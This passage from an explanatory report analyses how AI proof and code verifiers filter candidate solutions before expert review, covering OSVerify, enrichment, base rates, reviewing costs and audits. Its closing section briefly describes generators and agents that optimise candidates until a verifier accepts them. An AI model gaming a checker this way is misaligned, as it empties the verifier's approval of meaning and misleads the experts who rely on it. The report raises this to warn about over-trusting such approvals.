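Top-choice results are harder to compare. The research questions always have four correct solutions, while a coding pool may have none, which lowers the score that even an oracle can achieve. Enrichment factors are harder still to compare, because the maximum is 2.25 for a top choice among the nine solutions and 12.6 for QED.

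Some good studies of verifiers can't be included in this comparison. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) rewrite a proof as small self-contained steps and have a language model check each one separately. One of their tests uses 100 mathematics papers that all contain known errors. A verifier that rejected every paper would always be right, so they measure whether the verifier finds the errors. That shows how useful it would be to an author or referee, but not whether it would rank a correct proof near the top of a pool of candidates.

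### Where correct candidates are rarest

Among the studies with labels for every candidate, the coding study has the base rate closest to the example's. It divides OJBench, one of the harder benchmarks, into three difficulty levels. On the hard problems, a randomly chosen program was correct 7.3% of the time with the smaller generator and 9.9% with a larger one. The verifier raised these figures to 20.7% and 44.0%, enrichment factors of 2.8 and 4.4. On medium problems, the factors were only 1.5 and 1.7.

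Normalised gain gives the opposite order. Assuming an oracle would always succeed, the verifier covered 58% and 62% of the distance from chance to the oracle on the medium problems, but 14% and 38% on the hard ones. Both descriptions are accurate because, when correct programs are rare, the verifier raises a small chance of success by a larger factor but still fails most of the time.

The results by difficulty need caution because they don't fit the benchmark's overall result. With the smaller generator, the verifier's lead over a random pick was 6.0 points on OJBench overall, but 6.5, 27.3 and 13.4 points on the easy, medium and hard problems. An average can't be lower than all of its parts. The breakdown may leave out problems that no candidate solved, which would explain the mismatch and make the oracle's success rate exactly 100%. Some of the differences printed in the same table also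 don't match the scores beside them.

A few problems with many correct programs may also account for much of the 7.3% and of the verifier's gain. None of these studies reports results for a set of pools that each have about four correct candidates in 100. For proofs, testing a verifier on twenty such pools would require experts to label 2,000 candidates, nearly ten times as many as QED's verifier checked.

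## Deciding how far to rely on a verifier before human review

A verifier that beats chance is useful to a reviewer if the reading it saves is worth more than the correct candidates it rejects. Both amounts depend on the verifier's true and false positive rates and on the base rate of correct candidates.

### Reviews per correct candidate

Suppose a reviewer reads every candidate that the verifier accepts. The odds rule gives the number of incorrect candidates she reads for each correct one. Adding the correct one itself gives

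reviews per correct candidate found = 1 + (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR).

Nie and colleagues use this ratio as their measure of human effort.

A verifier that rejects at random has equal rates, so they cancel and leave 1/p, which is 25 in the example. This holds however much it rejects, because rejecting half the pool at random halves both the reading and the finds. The table compares random rejection with verifiers that do better.

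| Verifier | Candidates read, of 100 | Correct ones found, of 4 | Reviews per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| Rejects two-thirds at random | 33 | 1.3 | 25 |
| TPR 95%, FPR 30% | 32.6 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| TPR 75%, FPR 12.5% | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| TPR 10%, FPR 1% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.4 |

The verifier in the bottom row requires the fewest reviews per correct candidate but rejects nine-tenths of the correct candidates. A report of reviews per correct candidate should therefore always include the TPR.

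The ratio also depends heavily on the base rate. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30%, it rises from 8.6 to 32 if only 1% of candidates are correct, and to 316 if only 0.1% are. The verifier still removes about two-thirds of the reading in each case, but reviewers may not have time to read the rest.

A reviewer who needs only one correct candidate can stop sooner. If she reads the fourth row's 15 accepted candidates in random order, she needs to read four on average to find one of the three correct ones, compared with 20.2 in the unfiltered pool.

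The formula assumes that every review takes the same amount of work and ends in a clear verdict, but the work varies enormously. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* puts Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis at roughly 250,000 pages. Years of review can also end without a verdict. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees at a leading journal could not certify Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres.

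Reviewers make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. It found no confirmed serious error in a main result, but several checks were only partial. One apparent error arose because converting the manuscript from PDF had deleted a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the people who raised it later withdrew it.

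### OSVerify: rejecting many, losing few

Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify to reduce the number of reviews per correct solution without losing many correct ones. They cap the share of correct solutions the verifier may reject, for example at 5%, and then try to make it reject as many incorrect solutions as possible.

Their method relies on the idea that finding an error in a long proof is harder than checking an error that someone has already pointed out. OSVerify therefore separates the two jobs:

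1. A language model divides the solution into two parts and usually divides each part again.
2. An error proposer, also a language model, examines the whole solution and then each part, with the full text still in view, and lists possible errors.
3. A validator considers each possible error separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times per error.
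4. The solution's score is the highest number of "serious" verdicts that any one error received, because a single fatal error is enough. OSVerify rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

On research problems, the same language model had an AUROC of 0.90 when it judged proposed errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions. This supports the idea behind OSVerify but doesn't measure how much better OSVerify ranks solutions, since the 0.90 is for ranking errors. Another AI model supplied the labels for those errors.

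The main tests used two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, to imitate problems too hard for the verifier to solve. Putnam100 has 50 correct and 58 incorrect solutions to university competition problems. FirstProof-Eval has 35 correct and 59 incorrect solutions to 20 research problems. The table gives the share of incorrect solutions rejected when the verifier may reject at most 5% of correct ones. The last two columns apply these rates to a pool with a 4% base rate, assuming the verifier rejects the full 5% of correct solutions.

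| Method | Rejected, Putnam100 | Rejected, FirstProof-Eval | Reviews per correct one, Putnam100 rates | Reviews per correct one, FirstProof-Eval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, either model | 0% | 0% | 25 | 25 |
| Vote of 16, gpt-oss-120b | 38.4% | 35.9% | 16.6 | 17.2 |
| OSVerify, gpt-oss-120b | 70.4% | 58.0% | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 62.3% | 3.6 | 10.5 |
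| Vote of 16, gpt-5-mini | 58.1% | 42.6% | 11.6 | 15.5 |
| OSVerify, gpt-5-mini | 82.9% | 60.0% | 5.3 | 11.1 |

The single judge's zeros mean that it exceeded the limit, in which case Nie and colleagues count it as accepting everything. A single verdict has no threshold to adjust to meet the limit. With a 10% limit, the gpt-oss-120b judge stays within it on FirstProof-Eval and rejects 43.3% of the incorrect solutions.

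A vote has a threshold, but adding more votes doesn't close the gap with OSVerify. Increasing the votes from 16 to 64 with gpt-oss-120b barely changed the share rejected on either set. OSVerify uses a lot of computing, about 187,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per solution on a third benchmark, Hard2Verify, but it also beat the vote when both had the same token budget.

The trained validator learned from 1,687 proposed errors that Nie and colleagues labelled with the help of reference solutions. Training helped much more on Putnam100, which resembles the training problems, than on the research problems. The validator can't reject a solution for an error that the proposer missed, which limits how well it can perform. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator was already close to that limit, and training brought no improvement.

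According to the abstract, OSVerify reduces reviews of incorrect solutions by 46% on average, compared with the vote rather than with reading everything. That figure matches the average over the three benchmarks with gpt-oss-120b. The same calculation with gpt-5-mini gives about 35%.

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify, with stronger models, on real research. It found mistakes, which experts confirmed, in all 11 OpenAI preprints they gave it. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. This is a good result for finding errors, but it gives little evidence of how well OSVerify would filter papers. If a paper counts as correct when its conclusions hold, a filter that rejected all 11 for these mistakes would have discarded 11 correct papers.

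A second project paired OSVerify with an AI problem-solving system to work on the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. The system proved three open statements, OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and experts then confirmed them. Shurui Liu, who co-authored OSVerify, also wrote up the proofs. Nie and colleagues don't report how many other attempts OSVerify rejected or whether any of those were correct, so, as with QED, the successes can't be used to calculate a TPR or an enrichment factor.

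### Would the 5% limit hold on new problems?

Nie and colleagues used the test solutions to choose the thresholds for their main results, so every method in the table meets the limit by construction. The loss could be higher on new solutions.

A separate check on Putnam problems set the threshold so that at most one of 100 other correct solutions scored above it, which gives 90% confidence that the true loss is no more than 5%. OSVerify then rejected 2 of the 50 correct test solutions, or 4%. That is within the limit, but with a sample of 50, the true loss could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. The vote rejected nothing under the stricter limit. With a 10% limit, it rejected 29.3% of incorrect solutions and OSVerify rejected 81.0%.

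Confirming that a verifier's loss is low requires testing it on many correct solutions. The table shows how many it must accept, with no rejections, to establish each limit with 95% confidence.

| Largest acceptable loss | Correct solutions needed | Candidates to label at a 4% base rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 725 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,475 |
| 1% | 299 | 7,475 |

Each of the three benchmarks has fewer than 59 correct solutions, so none could have confirmed the 5% limit even if OSVerify had accepted every one. Several correct solutions to one problem also provide less evidence than the same number of solutions to different problems.

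The middle column is practical if the correct solutions come from problems already solved, but the confidence level then applies only to new solutions that resemble the old ones. A threshold set on competition solutions may reject far more than 5% of correct research proofs, which are longer and leave more steps to the reader.

Wrong labels can make the limit impossible to meet. Experts had marked 42 of the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify as correct, but Nie and colleagues re-examined them and found that five were wrong. Under the original labels, a verifier that rightly rejected those five would have appeared to reject 12% of the correct solutions, failing both the 5% and 10% limits.

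### How much screening can add

The value of a verifier also depends on how many candidates it screens for each one that a person reads. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on what this can achieve. In his model, a cheap process screens K items and an expensive one checks B of them. Checking at random gives a hit rate equal to the base rate, and screening can raise it to at most

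p + √(0.35 × J × K/B).

Here J is the mutual information between the screening result and the truth, which is the average number of bits the result gives about whether an item is worth checking. The number 0.35 is half the natural logarithm of 2. Screening four times as many items for the same number of checks doubles the second term.

The verifier that accepts 3 of the 4 correct candidates and 12 of the 96 incorrect ones has a J of about 0.056 bits, compared with 0.24 bits for a perfect verifier. With 100 candidates screened and 5 read, the formula's upper bound on the hit rate is 66%. The actual hit rate is 20%, because the reviewer picks her five at random from the 15 accepted candidates, of which 3 are correct. If she screened 400 candidates, the upper bound would rise to 100%, but the hit rate would still be 20%.

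The square root is therefore an upper limit, and the actual gain may be smaller. Lei You proves that reading the highest-scoring items can achieve square-root growth, but only when each score carries very little information and the share of items checked stays fixed as the pool grows. When people check a tiny share of a huge pool, the gain depends on how extreme the best scores are.

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 5% average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.5% average 2.89. Screening ten times as many items for the same number of checks then raises the screening gain by about 40%, while the upper limit on that gain more than triples. The gain grows more when scores have a heavier upper tail, becoming about two and a half times as large for a Pareto distribution with exponent 4. Lei You suggests doubling the pool as a practical test. If the best few candidates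 don't improve, more screening is probably not worth the computing.

The theory assumes that items are independent, that every check takes the same effort and reveals the truth, and that nobody designs items to score well. Items aren't independent if the pool contains near copies, and a check doesn't reveal the truth if experts can't determine whether a proof is correct.

Reviewers can also save time by checking parts of candidates. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose checking claims that many candidates share, and choosing the checks most likely to change which candidate ranks first. If 60 of the 100 proofs depend on the same false lemma, checking that lemma once rules out all 60. In an idealised pool of 64 candidates that contains every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six checks identify the correct candidate, whereas checking whole candidates takes 60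 checks to exceed a 95% success rate. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on questions about medical images, and report that it helps only when the evidence is reliable and separates the leading candidates.

### Work saved over sampling

Medical researchers faced a similar problem long before language models. A systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, can begin with thousands of search results, only a few of them relevant. *Reducing Workload in Systematic Review Preparation Using Automated Citation Classification* (Cohen et al., 2006) introduced work saved over sampling, a measure of how much reading a classifier saves.

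The measure is the share of items that people don't have to read, minus the share of relevant items lost. Random rejection scores zero on average, since skipping 5% of the items at random loses an average of 5% of the relevant ones. The verifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30% rejects 67.4% of the example pool and loses 5% of the correct candidates. It therefore scores 62.4%, which is the additional share of the pool that people can skip compared with random rejection at the same loss.

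Work saved over sampling equals (1 − p) × (TPR − FPR). When few candidates are correct, 1 − p is close to 1, so the measure hardly changes with the base rate. The same verifier would still score 65% with one correct candidate in 1,000, although the reviewer would then need 316 reviews to find each correct candidate. Work saved over sampling therefore suits someone who would otherwise read everything, while reviews per correct candidate is more useful to someone deciding whether to start.

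Work saved over sampling also lets saved reading offset lost correct candidates. The verifier with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 12.5% scores 60%, almost the same as the verifier that scores 62.4%, but it loses five times as many correct candidates. For this reason, researchers usually quote the measure at a fixed TPR, often 95%.

### When to stop reading, and what an audit costs

Someone who reads down a ranking has to decide when to stop. A long run without a correct candidate doesn't prove that none remain, because the others may be ranked near the bottom. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, base the decision on a random sample of the unread items. The reader tests the hypothesis that she has not yet found the target share of relevant items, and stops when the sample lets her reject it.

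Suppose a reviewer has read the top 400 of 1,000 candidates and found 38 correct ones. She has found at least 95% of all the correct candidates if she has missed no more than two. If she had missed three, a random sample of 379 of the remaining 600 would contain none of them just under 5% of the time. So to stop with 95% confidence, she would have to read 379 more chosen at random, for a total of 779, and find no correct ones among them. If she only needed to have found 80% of the correct candidates, a random sample of 155 with no correct ones would be enough.

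Auditing the candidates that a verifier rejects takes a lot of reviewing for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer samples 60 of 1,000 rejected candidates and finds none correct. At 95% confidence, as many as 47 of the 1,000 (4.7%) could still be correct, which is a higher rate than the 4% in the original pool. If 4% of the rejected candidates were correct, as expected if the verifier rejected at random, a sample of 60 would still contain no correct candidates 8% of the time.

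A verifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30% would leave about three correct candidates in every 1,000 it rejects. To confirm that there are no more than three, a reviewer would have to sample 527 of the 1,000 and find no correct ones. Testing the TPR directly needs fewer candidates. If the verifier accepts all 59 of a set of correct solutions, that puts an upper limit of 5% on the share of correct solutions it rejects. But the direct test usually has to borrow correct solutions from elsewhere, while sampling the rejections checks the candidates that the verifier is actually rejecting.

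A small audit can still catch a serious failure. If 20% of candidates are correct and the verifier rejects most of those, a random sample of 60 rejections will almost certainly include several correct candidates. When correct candidates are rare, finding none in a sample of that size is not reassuring.

### Lost discoveries and experts' time

People disagree about whether it is worse for a verifier to reject a correct solution or to pass an incorrect one. Nie and colleagues give priority to avoiding lost discoveries, because correct solutions to hard problems are rare and a rejected one may never be found again. Their second priority is to reduce how much the experts have to read while keeping losses within the limit.

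Others are more concerned about the workload for experts. In September 2026 the mathematician Henry Cohn published *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* as a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. As Nie and colleagues summarise it, he warned that people who produce AI solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift a lot of work onto the research community. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), writes that the world doesn't have enough experts to verify all the papers that OpenAI released in October. He fears that tens of thousands of such papers a month would bring the mathematical sciences to a halt.

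Tao has made a related argument about the value of the results. In a post from early September, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes, he worries that AI is using up the supply of good open problems and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. According to the Indian Express, he told an audience at Caltech in October that optimising problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". If another solved problem is worth less than it used to be, there is less reason to read a long list of doubtful candidates to find one, though neither of Tao's remarks is about reviewers' workload.

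Tao expects mathematicians to work on thousands of problems at once, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Suppose an AI system submits one solution to each of 5,000 problems, and 4% are correct. If experts review only the solutions accepted by a verifier with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30%, they avoid 3,370 reviews but lose 10 of the 200 correct solutions. Discarding the rejected solutions is therefore worthwhile if a correct solution is worth less than 337 reviews.

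More generally, a candidate is worth reading if its chance of being correct, multiplied by the value of a correct one, exceeds the value of the time spent reading it. A minor result might not justify 337 expert reviews, but a proof of a famous conjecture would. This rule can't settle Cohn's complaint, however, because it weighs benefits to some people against work done by others. A company that publishes thousands of unchecked proofs gets credit for the correct ones while others do the reading, so it has little reason to choose a strict threshold. If the company had to pay for the reviews, 1,630 accepted solutions would look expensive to check, even though 190 of them were correct.

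Low-ranked candidates can be kept. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that Tao suggests libraries of rough, automatically generated proofs that people later refine. Unread candidates could stay in such a library at almost no cost until a better verifier can examine them. They should be marked as unread, because readers could otherwise mistake a verifier's rejection for a finding that the proof is wrong.

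### Ignoring the ranking, ordering by it or discarding

How far a reviewer should rely on a verifier depends on what its tests have shown. The tests should use pools that come from the same generator as the ones she will work with, are the same size, and have a similar share of correct candidates.

1. Compare the verifier with random ordering and with the best simple rule, using the number of candidates she can actually read. In twenty pools like the example, it needs at least eight top-5 successes to beat chance at the 5% level.
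2. If it doesn't clearly beat random ordering, ignore the ranking. If it beats random ordering but not the simple rule, use the rule.
3. If it beats both on problems that played no part in choosing it, use it to decide what to read first. Keep the unread candidates.
4. Discard low-ranked candidates only after a separate test on correct solutions has shown that the loss is acceptably small, and only if the reading saved is worth more than the correct candidates lost.

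When the ranking is no better than chance, random order has the advantage of giving the reviewer a random sample of the pool. Her verdicts then give an unbiased estimate of the base rate and can be used to test the next verifier. If she reads only the candidates a verifier ranks highest, she learns nothing about the rest.

Using a verifier to decide which candidates to read first carries limited risk. A reviewer with time to read five of 100 candidates would have an 18.8% chance of success if she picked them at random, so even the worst ranking can lower her chance by only 18.8 percentage points. She can reduce the risk further by reading the top four and one chosen at random from the rest. After 60 pools, she will have read 60 randomly chosen candidates, which is too few to confirm that the verifier misses few correct candidates but enough to show if it misses many.

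Good top-5 success alone does not justify discarding the candidates a verifier ranks low. A verifier that ranks one correct candidate first and the other three last has perfect top-5 success, but discarding the bottom half of its ranking loses three of the four correct candidates. That loss doesn't matter to someone who needs only one proof, but it does to someone who wants every correct candidate, for example to find the simplest proof.

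The harm from a 5% loss also depends on how many correct candidates are in the pool. With one correct candidate, the verifier would reject the problem's only solution 5% of the time. It would almost never reject all of four correct candidates if its errors were independent. But errors on the same problem rarely are, so the verifier may reject all four correct proofs if they share an unusual method.

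### When to measure again

A verifier needs to be tested again when the generator changes, because its error rates can change even if the threshold stays the same. It also needs a new test when the way it receives candidates changes, as the missing bar in the converted PDF showed.

If only the base rate has changed, the reviewer can put the new value into the formula without repeating the test. But a lower base rate often means harder problems, on which the verifier may make more errors. She can watch for this as she reads. With a TPR of 95%, an FPR of 30% and a base rate of 4%, about one accepted candidate in nine should be correct. If these rates still hold, 25 accepted candidates in a row from different problems would all be wrong less than 5% of the time, so such a run is a good reason to stop and measure again.

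Candidates need the most caution when they have been optimised against the verifier, as when developers train a generator to get high scores or an agent rewrites a proof until the verifier accepts it. Every finished candidate then has the verifier's approval, whether or not it is correct, so another verdict from the same verifier adds little. In the Langlands project, OSVerify gave feedback while the system was still working on the proofs, so its acceptance of the final versions was not an independent test. The evidence that the proofs are correct comes from the experts who checked them afterwards. Anyone using a verifier in this way needs either people to read the finished candidates or a second verifier that was not used to produce the candidates and has been tested on the finished ones.
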